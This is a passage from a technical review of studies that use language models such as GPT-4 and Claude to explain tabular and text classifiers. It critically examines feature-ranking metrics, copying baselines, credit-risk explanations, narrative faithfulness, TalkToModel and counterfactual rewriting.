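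Kroeger and colleagues also stress that GPT-4 beat SHAP, but this mostly reflects what the metrics measure. The size of a weight indicates how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature. A SHAP score also depends on the applicant's own value for the feature, so a feature with a large weight correctly gets a score near zero if that value is average. On Adult, SHAP's top feature matched the largest weight in only 2% of cases, while a random choice matched it in 6%. A method that does worse than chance on a metric is usually measuring something else. LIME and the perturbation prompts have an advantage in this comparison because they use small changes around the input, as PGI and PGU do.

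For the review classifier, the prompt lists sets of deleted words and the resulting change in the output. On the Amazon reviews, the words that GPT-4 chose with Perturb ICL beat a random choice by about 35% on the text version of PGI, compared with 30% for LIME with 16 samples and about 41% for full LIME. GPT-4 also beat several methods that use the gradients of the network's layers. Guidance helped on Yelp, where the improvement over chance rose from roughly 10% to 30%, but it made the results worse on Amazon and IMDb.

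Small changes to the prompt had large effects. GPT-4 gave better rankings when the prompt listed the change in each feature than when it listed the altered values, which required GPT-4 to do the subtraction itself. More examples didn't always help. Agreement with the true ranking fell with 64 examples, whereas LIME improves with more samples. Kroeger and colleagues suspect that the models had difficulty finding the relevant information in longer prompts.

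On Adult, GPT-4's rank agreement was 48% higher than GPT-3.5's, and a later preview version of GPT-4 did better still on most metrics. With Perturb ICL, 18% of GPT-4's replies on the Adult logistic regression were either refusals or in a format the script couldn't read, compared with none with the guided prompt.

The method was also slow. GPT-4 took about 26 minutes on average to explain 100 cases, compared with 10 seconds for SHAP and just over one second for LIME.

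### A regression done by eye

Perturb ICL prompts GPT-4 to do roughly what LIME does, finding the features whose changes correlate with changes in the output. The Blood prompt paraphrased above is short enough to analyse by hand. The table below gives the average change in each feature for the eight lines where the output stayed at 0 and for the eight where it became 1.

| Feature | Average change, output stayed 0 | Average change, output became 1 | Difference | Average size of change |
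|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | −0.28 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| C | −0.17 | +0.17 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| B | −0.02 | +0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| D | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Ordering the features by the difference gives A, C, B, D, which is the true ranking. GPT-4 gave the same answer with similar reasoning, noting that the output tended to be 0 when A rose and 1 when A fell. For another donor and the same target, it made similar remarks about A, B and C but then listed them alphabetically, which put B and C in the wrong order.

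The last column of the table ranks the features correctly without using the outputs, which is a problem for the experiment. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average size of a change should be about 0.08 for every feature. It is 0.29 for A because the researchers favoured altered inputs on which the target was most confident. A target that is close to linear is most confident about inputs in which the features with the largest weights have changed a lot, so the selection of inputs alone reveals which features matter.

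At least one reply suggests that GPT-4 could use this clue. Asked about the Adult data, it wrote that the examples were not enough to determine the ranking, then offered an educated guess "based on the magnitude of the changes". It correctly ranked D first. We can't tell from one reply how much the clue contributed to the scores, but choosing the 16 lines at random would remove the clue. The first version of the study included random selection as an alternative.

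The selection also complicates the comparison with LIME. The 16-sample version of LIME draws its samples at random, so GPT-4 had more informative examples. But LIME fits the target's probabilities, while GPT-4 saw only whether the class had changed. The result shows that GPT-4 can infer feature importance from a small, well-chosen set of examples about as well as LIME can from a small random set.

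These explanations are model-grounded, because the prompt would have contained different outputs if the classifier had depended on B and D. The prompts also call the features A, B, C and D and don't mention blood donation, so GPT-4 had little opportunity to simulate the target from general knowledge of why donors return.

The first version of the study had a fourth prompt, Prediction-based ICL, which the expanded version left out. It came closer to simulation, asking the language model to predict the target's output for a new input from the same kind of examples and then name the most important features. The hope was that GPT-4 would learn the task and notice which features it was using. The results were almost the same as with Perturb ICL. Feature agreement on Blood was 0.789 with the prediction step and 0.790 without it, and on Adult it was 0.598 with the step and 0.589 without it.

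Hiding the names was good experimental design, but it kept the experiments on tables from testing the main reasons to use a language model as an explainer. GPT-4 couldn't apply domain knowledge because it didn't know the domain, and nobody scored its prose. An ordinary regression is faster at fitting a line through 16 points, and it doesn't lapse into listing features in alphabetical order.

The reviews are different because GPT-4 has learned what the words mean. "Wonderful" is usually praise, and any good review classifier presumably treats it that way, so GPT-4 could find some of the important words without using the classifier's outputs. We can't tell from the published results how much it relied on word meanings and how much on evidence about the target model. One control would be to replace the words with codes. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses a version of the prompt as a baseline for its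 own attribution method, and that version lists only the index numbers of the features that remain in each altered input.

In one published reply, GPT-4 seems to have relied on the examples. For the review "It looked like a wonderful story", it ranked "it", "looked" and "like" as the most important words and left out "wonderful". However, GPT-4 reasoned incorrectly, stating that the examples removed "it" twice and that the output changed both times, when "it" is among the removed words in at least seven examples. The metrics would not penalise this mistake, because they use only the last line of the reply.

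### What feature names would add

In practice, an explainer would normally see the features' real names. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much names matter when language models predict numbers from examples. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 scientific datasets, with and without the real variable names. The names raised the median R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) by 0.34 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100. Names attached to the wrong columns hardly helped.

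Ma and colleagues' controlled tests are more relevant to explanation. In one, two inputs had identical values in every example, so the examples could not show which input played which role in the formula. The models' predictions followed the roles that the inputs' names implied, and swapping the names reversed the predicted relation. As the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions gradually shifted towards the examples. For four of the five models, the shift resembled Bayesian updating, in which a prior belief has less influence as evidence accumulates.

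If in-context explainers behave the same way, adding feature names to a Perturb ICL prompt would probably improve the scores on ordinary targets, because an ordinary loan classifier does depend on income. It could make the explanations worse for a target that depends on something unexpected. Sixteen examples are few enough for the names to have a noticeable influence. Scientific knowledge is a good guide to the relations in nature that Ma and colleagues studied, but it is less reliable for a trained classifier, which may have picked up a quirk of its data.

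### How well language models read tables

When features have no names, inferring their importance depends on how well a language model can work with columns of numbers. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) found that language models could do linear regression from examples in a prompt. On a task where only one of three variables mattered, Claude 3 had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for an actual linear regression.

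More recent evidence suggests that this ability weakens as tables get wider. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to classify new rows, given the whole training table in a single prompt and no tools. They varied the number of columns by random projection, which replaces the original columns with random mixtures of them. Claude's accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, and by about 16 columns it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. The accuracy of eight standard methods held steady or improved. Claude could still find and copy a particular column among 60, so its trouble was with combining columns rather than reading the table.

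These results partly conflict with those of Ma and colleagues, whose models predicted well on tables with up to 30 features. Feature names explain part of the difference, since a random mixture of columns has no meaningful name. But Ma and colleagues found that predictions kept improving with more examples even without feature names, so something else about the tasks must matter too.

The finding about columns casts doubt on a suggestion in *In-Context Explainers* that language models may be better suited to datasets with more features. The evidence is that GPT-4's lead over a group of weak baselines, including SHAP and random order, was larger on Adult and Credit than on Blood and Recidivism. But GPT-4 fell further behind LIME on the larger datasets. Ranking features is a different task from classifying rows, though, and nobody has tested Claude Opus 4.6 on ranking features in this way.

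Perturb ICL gives the language model the data and task of a regression, but the model may not perform a regression internally. On tables with two columns, Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude's predictions resembled those of methods that classify a point by its distance from known examples. They matched a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar example, on 91% of the points tested. On the wider tables in their main benchmark, none of 252 standard classifiers matched Claude's predictions more than 65% of the time.

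They also asked Claude to state the rule it had used on 20 two-column tasks. In 14 of them, the stated rule did not match the structure of the data, although Claude's predictions were largely right in four of those 14. An in-context explainer could likewise rank features well but give a false account of the pattern behind the ranking.

### Copying an explanation

Explain ICL has the most impressive scores. In this method, GPT-4 received four gradient-based feature rankings and produced one for a new input. Its feature agreement on logistic regression was 0.997 on both the Blood and Recidivism datasets. Kroeger and colleagues conclude that four examples are enough for a language model to mimic an existing explainer, although GPT-4 could get a perfect score on logistic regression by copying any of the four rankings.

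Logistic regression computes p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)), where wᵢ is the weight of feature i. The gradient of p with respect to that feature is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p)·wᵢ.

The factor p(1 − p) depends on the applicant but is the same for every feature. Suppose features A, B and C have weights 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. For an applicant with p = 0.9, the gradients are 0.180, 0.135 and 0.045. For an applicant with p = 0.5, they are 0.500, 0.375 and 0.125. The ranking is A, B, C for both applicants and would be the same for any other. All four examples in the prompt therefore contain the same ranking, which is also the correct answer for the new input.

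SHAP's feature rankings vary between applicants. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score on the log-odds scale is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where wᵢ is its weight, xᵢ is the applicant's value and mᵢ is the average value. Suppose features A, B and C have weights of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. An applicant who is above average by 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0 on these features gets scores of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.5, so the ranking is B, C, A. Another who is above average by 1.0, 0.2 and 0.4 gets scores of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2, so the ranking is A, B, C. An explainer that copied the first applicant's ranking for the second would put all three features in the wrong place.

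The next table compares the original methods with GPT-4's imitations of them on logistic regression. Each cell again gives feature agreement and then rank agreement with the true weights, but these scores cover the full ranking, not just the top three features.

| Dataset | Gradients | Imitation of gradients | SHAP | Imitation of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 0.996 | 0.773 / 0.516 | 0.684 / 0.401 |
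| Recidivism | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 0.990 | 0.670 / 0.200 | 0.666 / 0.216 |
| Credit | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.984 / 0.896 | 0.525 / 0.086 | 0.543 / 0.067 |
| Adult | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.938 / 0.801 | 0.662 / 0.107 | 0.676 / 0.069 |

GPT-4's imitations of gradient-based explanations look like copies. On the Adult dataset, it imitated three gradient-based methods whose feature rankings are the same for every person when the model is a logistic regression. Feature agreement was 0.938 for all three, with a standard error that rounds to zero, so GPT-4 probably gave nearly the same answer for every person and made the same error each time it copied the 13 letters.

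The similar scores for SHAP and GPT-4's imitation of it don't show that the imitation worked, because both columns measure agreement with the classifier's weights, not agreement between GPT-4 and SHAP. Two rankings can each agree moderately with the weights but disagree with each other about most applicants. Testing the imitation would require comparing GPT-4's ranking with SHAP's for each applicant.

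GPT-4's imitations of SHAP and of a related method, gradient times input, sometimes scored slightly higher than the originals. Kroeger and colleagues take this as a hint that language models can use their internal knowledge to improve an explanation. That seems unlikely when the features are called A, B and C. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4 blended the four example rankings. Blending would average out some of the differences between applicants and leave a ranking closer to the classifier's overall weights. GPT-4's ranking would then score higher despite imitating SHAP less accurately.

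One entry in the tables is doubtful. In the first version, GPT-4's imitation of LIME on Blood scored 0.708 for feature agreement and 0.465 for rank agreement, far below LIME itself. In the expanded version, the scores are 1.000 and 0.978, while the other imitations on Blood are unchanged. The new entry also has a PGU of 0.000, compared with 0.008 for LIME's own perfect ranking, and no ranking should beat the correct one by that much.

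A neural network's gradients can change from one input to another, so copying a ranking from the prompt may not work. GPT-4's imitations still came close to the originals on most datasets. On Adult, PGI was 0.230 for the imitation of gradients and 0.234 for the gradients themselves. But a network may rely mainly on the same few features for every input, and then a fixed ranking would again do well. The published tables include a random baseline but not one that repeats a ranking from the prompt, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 adapted its answer to the new input.

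Explain ICL also gives GPT-4 very little evidence about the case it is explaining. The prompt contains that applicant's features and the classifier's output, and everything else in it concerns four other people. The explanation is model-grounded to the extent that the four rankings depend on the classifier. But those rankings support a claim about what the classifier generally relies on, not about what was different in this applicant's case.

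### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the three prompts with the leading language models of 2025 or 2026. Geng and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in a different experiment on credit risk. Stronger models might well produce better rankings, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and a model that can run code could compute the regression exactly. A replication would also need to select the altered inputs at random and include a baseline that copies a ranking from the prompt.

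*ExplainerPFN* (2026) also learns from examples, but uses a model built for tables instead of a language model. This model estimates SHAP-style scores from a record of the target model's inputs and outputs, without querying the target or seeing example explanations. The paper compares these estimates with SHAP's own attributions, a comparison missing from the Explain ICL experiments. The estimates were competitive with those of explainers that had learned from a few SHAP examples, but they became less reliable as the number of features grew.

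## Explaining a credit model with and without its attributions

Kroeger and colleagues gave their language models the target model's outputs but hid the feature names in the tables. Geng and colleagues did nearly the opposite in an experiment on credit risk. Their language models saw an applicant's details with the real feature names, such as annual income and loan grade, but no outputs for altered versions of the application. In a separate task, the same language models received the target model's feature ranking and only had to report it.

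### The translator and the autonomous explainer

The study's two target models are a logistic regression and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. XGBoost can represent interactions, such as income mattering only when the loan is large. Both were trained on 70% of the study's LendingClub loans. The explainers were GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. They explained predictions for 500 of the remaining loans, split equally among correctly predicted defaults, correctly predicted repayments, missed defaults and false alarms.

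For each loan, Geng and colleagues ranked the 24 features by their contribution to the target's output and used this ranking as the answer key. For XGBoost, the contributions are SHAP scores. For the logistic regression, each contribution is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature.

As a translator, the language model receives the reference ranking with instructions to copy the names in order. It must not explain anything or use its knowledge of credit risk to rearrange the names.

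As an autonomous explainer, the language model receives the applicant's 24 values and the predicted probability of default, and must name the features that most likely contributed to the prediction. The description of the method also lists whether the borrower repaid as an input, but the published prompts don't include it. This outcome would have revealed little about the credit model, which made its prediction without knowing it. The few-shot prompt adds the two training loans with the highest and lowest predicted probabilities of default, along with the features that contributed most to each prediction.

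The zero-shot answers are simulated explanations, because the prompt would be the same if the lender swapped in another logistic regression that gave this applicant the same probability. The two worked examples add some evidence about the target model, and the translator's ranking comes entirely from measurements of that model.

### Overlap@K, Kendall's tau and the level of chance

The study scores a ranking in two ways. One is Overlap@K, the share of the reference's top K features that also appear in the explainer's top K. Kroeger and colleagues measured the same quantity under the name feature agreement.

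Kendall's tau measures whether two rankings put features in the same order. It takes every pair of features and checks whether both rankings agree on which comes first:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Geng and colleagues compute it only over features that appear in both top-K lists. Suppose the reference's top four features are A, B, C, D and the explainer's are B, A, E, C. The lists share three features, so Overlap@4 is 0.75. Of the three pairs, A–C and B–C are in the same order and A–B is reversed, so τ is 1/3. When two lists share only two features, τ can only be 1 or −1, so it means little for short lists that barely overlap.

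An explainer that picked four of the 24 features at random would include any given reference feature with probability 4/24. On average, it would share 4 × 4/24 = 0.67 features with the reference, for an Overlap@4 of 4/24, or about 0.167. For lists of K features, the chance score is K/24, so a score of 0.83 at K = 20 is no better than chance.

### Near-perfect copying and near-random guessing

The translators made one error in 3,000 outputs, when Claude wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "2 Years". They copied every other list perfectly, with an overlap and a τ of 1. But a single line of code can also copy a list, and the translators did not have to write a sentence, state a direction or reconcile the ranking with an applicant's data.

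The autonomous explainers did far worse. The table shows their mean Overlap@4 and the share of loans for which they named none of the reference's top four features.

| Target and explainer | Overlap@4, zero-shot | Overlap@4, two examples | None right, zero-shot | None right, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 31% | 3% |
| Logistic regression, Claude | 0.064 | 0.415 | 76% | 16% |
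| Logistic regression, Gemini | 0.067 | 0.182 | 73% | 42% |
| XGBoost, GPT-4-turbo | 0.214 | 0.383 | 30% | 8% |
| XGBoost, Claude | 0.233 | 0.321 | 27% | 16% |
| XGBoost, Gemini | 0.102 | 0.204 | 61% | 34% |
| Random choice | 0.167 | 0.167 | 46% | 46% |

Without examples, three of the six scores are slightly above chance and three are well below it. None of the 2,994 usable zero-shot answers included all four reference features and only ten included three, whereas random choice would have produced about 23 answers with three or more. The best result in the table, from GPT-4-turbo with two examples on the logistic regression, is equivalent to about two correct features out of four.

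Asking for all 24 features gave similar results. Gemini usually returned only one or two, so the comparison covers the other two language models. On XGBoost, zero-shot Overlap@5 was 0.228 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.242 for Claude, compared with 0.208 by chance. On the logistic regression, GPT-4-turbo reached 0.392, its only zero-shot result clearly better than chance, while Claude stayed at 0.210.

### Beliefs about credit in place of measurements

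Geng and colleagues explain the zero-shot results by the lack of attributions in the prompt. Without them, the language models rely on general assumptions about credit risk and select features that usually matter to lenders, whether or not those features mattered to this classifier.

This account fits the below-chance scores better than random guessing does. Random guessing would score about 0.167, so to score 0.064 over 500 loans, Claude must have consistently preferred features that the reference ranked low. Claude's ordering also supports this account, because Claude tended to reverse the target's order among the features that both it and the reference placed in their top ten for the logistic regression (τ = −0.238).

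A sample ranking printed with the translator prompt, apparently for the logistic regression, suggests where the language models' beliefs differed from the target model. Debt-to-income ratio ranks 11th, the share of available credit in use 16th and the interest rate 17th, although many analysts would mention at least one of these first. The published results don't list the features that the language models chose, so where the beliefs differed is a guess.

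Geng and colleagues also suggest that zero-shot scores were higher on XGBoost because it predicts defaults better than the logistic regression, so its attributions may be closer to what experts believe about credit. That is possible, but the difference is large only for Claude, and the different formulas behind the two answer keys could also produce it.

None of this tests the account directly. A direct test would hide the feature names, as Kroeger and colleagues did, or swap them between columns and check whether the answers followed the names.

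### Why two examples help more with the linear target

Two worked examples raised GPT-4-turbo's Overlap@4 by 0.32 on the logistic regression and by 0.17 on XGBoost. For Claude, the gains were 0.35 and 0.09. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the two models. A logistic regression has one coefficient per column, the same for every borrower. If the loan amount contributes heavily for one borrower, it will contribute heavily for anyone else who asks for as much. In XGBoost, the contribution of the loan amount can depend on the borrower's income, the purpose of the loan and much else, so the rankings for two borrowers are of little help in predicting the ranking for a third.

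A simpler explanation is that the language models copied answers from the prompt. The two examples for the logistic regression list seven different features in total. If most borrowers' top four came from those seven, an explainer that picked four of the seven at random would score 4/7, or 0.571, which is higher than any language model scored. In the printed sample ranking, the top four are highest credit score, lowest credit score, loan sub-grade and annual income. The second example lists the same four features, so copying its answer would have earned a perfect overlap. As with Explain ICL, the study needed a baseline that repeats the answers in the prompt.

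The examples are also odd ones to learn from, and typical borrowers might have been better. The lowest-risk borrower reported an annual income of $6 million and asked for $5,000. Income naturally came first in that ranking, but this is little help to an explainer when the borrower earns $30,000.

*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) reports a related result on clinical data, although it examined the features that a language model cited for its own predictions. It measured their overlap with the features used by a conventional model, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Worked examples raised the overlap only from 0.145 to 0.204, while supplying SHAP values raised it to 0.658. With SHAP values alone, however, the accuracy of the language model's predictions improved by only three percentage points. The language model repeated the attributions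 without making much use of them, which is a reason to doubt that the translators' perfect scores show comprehension.

### How good is the answer key?

A low overlap counts as error only if the reference ranking is right, and the ranking for the logistic regression can be misleading because it multiplies coefficients by values without first subtracting the averages. Suppose the coefficients are −0.01 for each point of credit score and +0.2 for each recent credit inquiry. The average applicant has a score of 700 and one inquiry, and this applicant has a score of 700 and six inquiries. Multiplying coefficients by values gives −7.0 for the credit score and +1.2 for inquiries, so the credit score ranks first, even though her score is average and only her number of inquiries is unusual. Subtracting the averages first, as SHAP does for a linear model, gives 0 and +1.0, so inquiries rank first.

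The uncentred ranking depends on where a feature's scale starts. If the lender recorded credit scores as points above 660 and lowered the intercept by 6.6 to compensate, every prediction would stay the same, but the contribution of this applicant's credit score would shrink from −7.0 to −0.4 and inquiries would rank first. Standardising the features before training would avoid the problem, but Geng and colleagues do not describe doing so. An explainer that named the inquiries could therefore lose marks for a sensible answer.

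Near-duplicate features also lower an explainer's score. In every application printed in the study, the highest credit score is exactly four points above the lowest. Loan grade and sub-grade are also nearly the same information, and the loan amount largely determines the monthly payment. Suppose the reference's top four features are the two credit scores, sub-grade and income. An explainer that names the lowest credit score, grade, income and debt-to-income ratio scores only 0.5, even though it has found all the underlying facts.

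SHAP rankings also depend on encoding. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a classifier and the SHAP explainer fixed and changed only how they represented age. For one person in a US income dataset, grouping ages into 12 ranges moved age from first to fifth in importance. In some cases it moved by as many as 20 places. Grouping can lower a feature's rank because SHAP assigns less importance to a value that resembles everyone else's. For example, an age of 30 may be unusual among a lender's applicants, but a wider range such as "under 50" is not.

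The choice of attribution method matters about as much. On Pratama and Tseng's credit ensemble, SHAP and LIME barely agreed on the order of the features and shared only one of their top three. If two standard methods that query the same model agree so little, an overlap of 0.515 with one of them doesn't mean that half the answer is wrong. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that linear and tree-based models get systematically different attributions even when their predictions are identical. A zero-shot explainer gets almost the same prompt for both kinds of model, so it has little basis for giving the different answers needed to match both sets of attributions.

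These faults make the scores a poor measure of how wrong the autonomous explainers were, but they don't make the zero-shot explanations any better grounded. A measure like Kroeger and colleagues' prediction gap would not need the answer key, because it tests the features each explainer names against the target model.

### From a ranking to a paragraph

Lenders who use a language model as a translator would want prose rather than a copied list. To write that prose, the model has to state whether each factor helped or hurt, and usually why. *How good is my story?* (2024) introduced a way to check such text. One language model writes a narrative from a table of SHAP values, and another extracts the narrative's claims about each feature. A program then compares those claims with the table.

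Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used this method on 400 adverse decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission. The models being explained were random forests, another kind of tree ensemble. Five language models received each person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, including their signs, and wrote an explanation addressed to that person. The extraction was fully correct for 94 of the 100 explanations the researchers checked by hand.

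| Language model | Correct feature values | Correct direction | Correct rank | Correct direction, German credit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |

The direction percentages are per feature, and each narrative covers three features. If errors were independent, about 4% of Claude's narratives and 64% of GPT-4o mini's would get at least one direction wrong. So the perfect copying that Geng and colleagues found doesn't carry over to prose, though the best model comes fairly close.

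The errors are also the clearest evidence that the language models relied on prior beliefs. In 86% of the cases where a narrative got a feature's direction wrong, it presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad decision. On the German credit data, having no checking account, having no known savings and having a credit history labelled "critical" all counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience helped every employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability. The prompt included the correct sign each time. Pratama and Tseng suspected the same cause behind Phi-2's account of the venture loan, but they had only one case.

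Other errors came partly from the prompt. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, the models were asked to explain that decision but were given three top features that all pointed towards passing. Both Mistral models invented reasons for the decision, telling students who had never failed a class about their past difficulties.

GPT-4o mini made such mistakes more often for women in the promotion data, getting the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Women more often had one to five years of experience, and that value triggers the error, so hiding the employee's sex would not fix the disparity. Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant differences of this kind between groups for Claude or GPT-4.1.

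Checking the text and sending it back for correction helps. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90% in the best case, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three rounds of feedback. Like the other checks, theirs compares the prose with the SHAP table but does not test whether the table is faithful to the target model.

### Reasons for a refused applicant

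Geng and colleagues asked for four features because explanations of credit refusals usually give only a few reasons. In the United States, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on refusal notices, says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids leaving out a principal one. According to *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew a 2022 circular about refusals based on complex algorithms in May 2025, but the accuracy requirement is in the interpretation itself.

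A zero-shot explanation gives a lender no basis for meeting that requirement. Under the interpretation, a lender must disclose the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even when its connection to creditworthiness isn't clear. General beliefs are most likely to mislead in such cases, because a language model reasoning from what lenders usually care about would overlook that kind of factor.

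Model-grounded attributions are a better starting point, but they still need care. The interpretation allows various methods of selecting reasons. Both of its examples select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, either among all applicants or among those who barely passed. The study's ranking for the logistic regression multiplies coefficients by raw values, which doesn't compare the applicant with an average, so it might be unsuitable for a notice. The rankings also have no signs, so they don't show which factors counted against a refused applicant, and those are the factors she needs.

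Even accurate attributions can leave out relevant information. In Pratama and Tseng's ensemble, the loan grade already reflects the applicant's record of past defaults, so the separate default feature receives almost no attribution. A notice based on those attributions could cite the grade without mentioning the defaults behind it.

The notice hardly needs a language model. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so naming the factor, such as "length of residence", is enough. A template can print the names of the top factors without reversing the direction of their effects. European law may require more, since the EU AI Act gives people affected by high-risk systems, including credit scoring, a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A language model could help write that explanation, provided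 the lender takes the factors and their directions from the classifier and checks the finished text against them.

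## Using a language model inside an explanation procedure

In the credit study, the translators were used at the end of the explanation procedure, after other software had measured what the classifier depended on. A language model can also be used earlier, to choose the right measurement for a question, write altered inputs to try on the target model, or plan a whole series of experiments. In each case, the procedure still runs the target and uses its outputs to establish what is true of it. The resulting explanations pass the replacement test, because a different target would return different outputs. They can still be wrong, and the point where errors enter depends on the language model's job.

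### Turning a question into an operation

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes TalkToModel, a system that answers questions about classifiers for tabular data. In one conversation, the classifier predicts diabetes from eight features. The user asks what it predicts for patients older than 30, and how those predictions would change if the patients' body mass index (BMI) went up by 10. TalkToModel answers in three steps.

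1. Parse the question. A language model translates it into a small programming language of about two dozen operations. This question needs "filter" to select the patients over 30, "predict" to get their predictions, "change" to add 10 to each BMI, and "predict" again.
2. Run the operations. Ordinary code selects the patients, edits the BMI column and queries the classifier.
3. Fill in a template. The reply states that the classifier predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the group, and for 69.9% after the change.

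The user then asks how important BMI is for the same group. Another operation looks up the previous filter, so the user doesn't have to repeat it. BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among the eight features.

The language model only parses the question, and the numbers come from the classifier. The parser is T5, a small language model that Slack and colleagues trained on synthetic pairs of questions and parses, typically 20,000 to 40,000 for each dataset. While T5 writes a parse, the system blocks any word that would break the grammar of the programming language.

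A valid parse can still misrepresent the user's question. On questions that crowd workers had reworded, the largest T5 produced exactly the right parse for 77% of questions about the diabetes data, 66% about COMPAS and 64% about German credit. When the right parse combined operations in a way that didn't appear in the training pairs, the figures fell to 51%, 24% and 45% respectively. GPT-J, a larger model that worked only from examples in its prompt, never got above 45% overall. Today's language models would presumably do much better, but they would make the same type of error. For example, a user who asks about men over 20 might get an accurate figure for men over 30. The templates offer some protection because each reply restates the group and the change it describes.

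"Why" questions raise a further problem, since LIME and SHAP can give different answers. TalkToModel runs LIME with four settings and Kernel SHAP with one, then tests all five rankings on the target. It scores each ranking by how far the output moves when it adds small random noise to the top features, much like Kroeger and colleagues' prediction gap. It gives the user the highest-scoring ranking and uses a separate stability check to break near-ties. The score probably shares the prediction gap's bias towards methods that measure sensitivity to small changes, as LIME does. TalkToModel therefore chooses an explanation based on the effect of small changes, which may not be what the user meant by "why".

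In a user study, 45 health care workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered questions about a diabetes classifier. Each participant used TalkToModel for half of the questions and a popular point-and-click dashboard for the rest. Of the questions they completed, the health care workers answered 92% correctly with TalkToModel and 66% with the dashboard. The machine learning group answered 100% correctly with TalkToModel and 63% with the dashboard. The system could compute the answer to every question, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. The study therefore shows that people could find measurements quickly and read them correctly, but it didn't test whether they could predict what the classifier would do next.

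Slack and colleagues used templates so that the system could not make anything up in its replies. They suggest that language models might write the replies in future. That would make the conversation more natural, but it would also bring back the errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues found in narratives written from SHAP values, such as reversing the direction of a feature's effect and inventing reasons for it.

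### Writing counterfactual texts

Adding 10 to a BMI is easy because BMI is a column in a table, but a restaurant review has no column for service. To measure how much a sentiment classifier depends on service, someone has to rewrite the review. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to do this. The model changes one concept in a text and leaves the rest alone, and the classifier then classifies both versions. In the paper's example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter becomes one that praises all three.

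Let x be the original text, in which the concept T has the value t, and let x̃ be the rewritten text, in which it has the value t′. The estimated effect of the change on the target model f is

effect(x) = f(x̃) − f(x).

A classifier of star ratings returns five probabilities, so the effect is a list of five differences. Suppose the probability of five stars is 0.15 for the original review and 0.60 for the new one. The change in service then added 0.45 to that probability. Averaging over many reviews gives an estimate of the causal concept effect,

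CaCE = E[f(X) | do(T = t′)] − E[f(X) | do(T = t)].

The notation do(T = t′) means setting the concept to t′, rather than selecting reviews that already have that value. Restaurants with friendly waiters may also have better food. If so, comparing reviews that praise the service with reviews that criticise it would attribute part of the effect of food to service, just as the effect of postcode was attributed to income in the earlier example.

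The language model needs a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, to determine what to leave unchanged. Gat and colleagues give the example of a classifier that suggests diagnoses from a patient's message to an online clinic. The patient reports a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and in their graph the cough can cause the sore throat. To measure the direct effect of the cough, the language model should make the cough milder and keep the sore throat as it was. To measure the total effect, it should also let the throat improve as much as it would in a real patient. They gave GPT-4 the instruction for the total effect and printed two of its rewrites. One left the sore throat almost unchanged, and the other made it clearly milder. Running the classifier can't show which rewrite is better, because that depends on how often coughs cause sore throats.

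Calling a language model for every explanation is slow and expensive, so Gat and colleagues also offer a cheaper method, matching. Instead of writing a new review, it searches a pool D of existing reviews that already have the value t′ and picks the most similar one:

match(x) = argmax over x′ in D of s(φ(x), φ(x′)).

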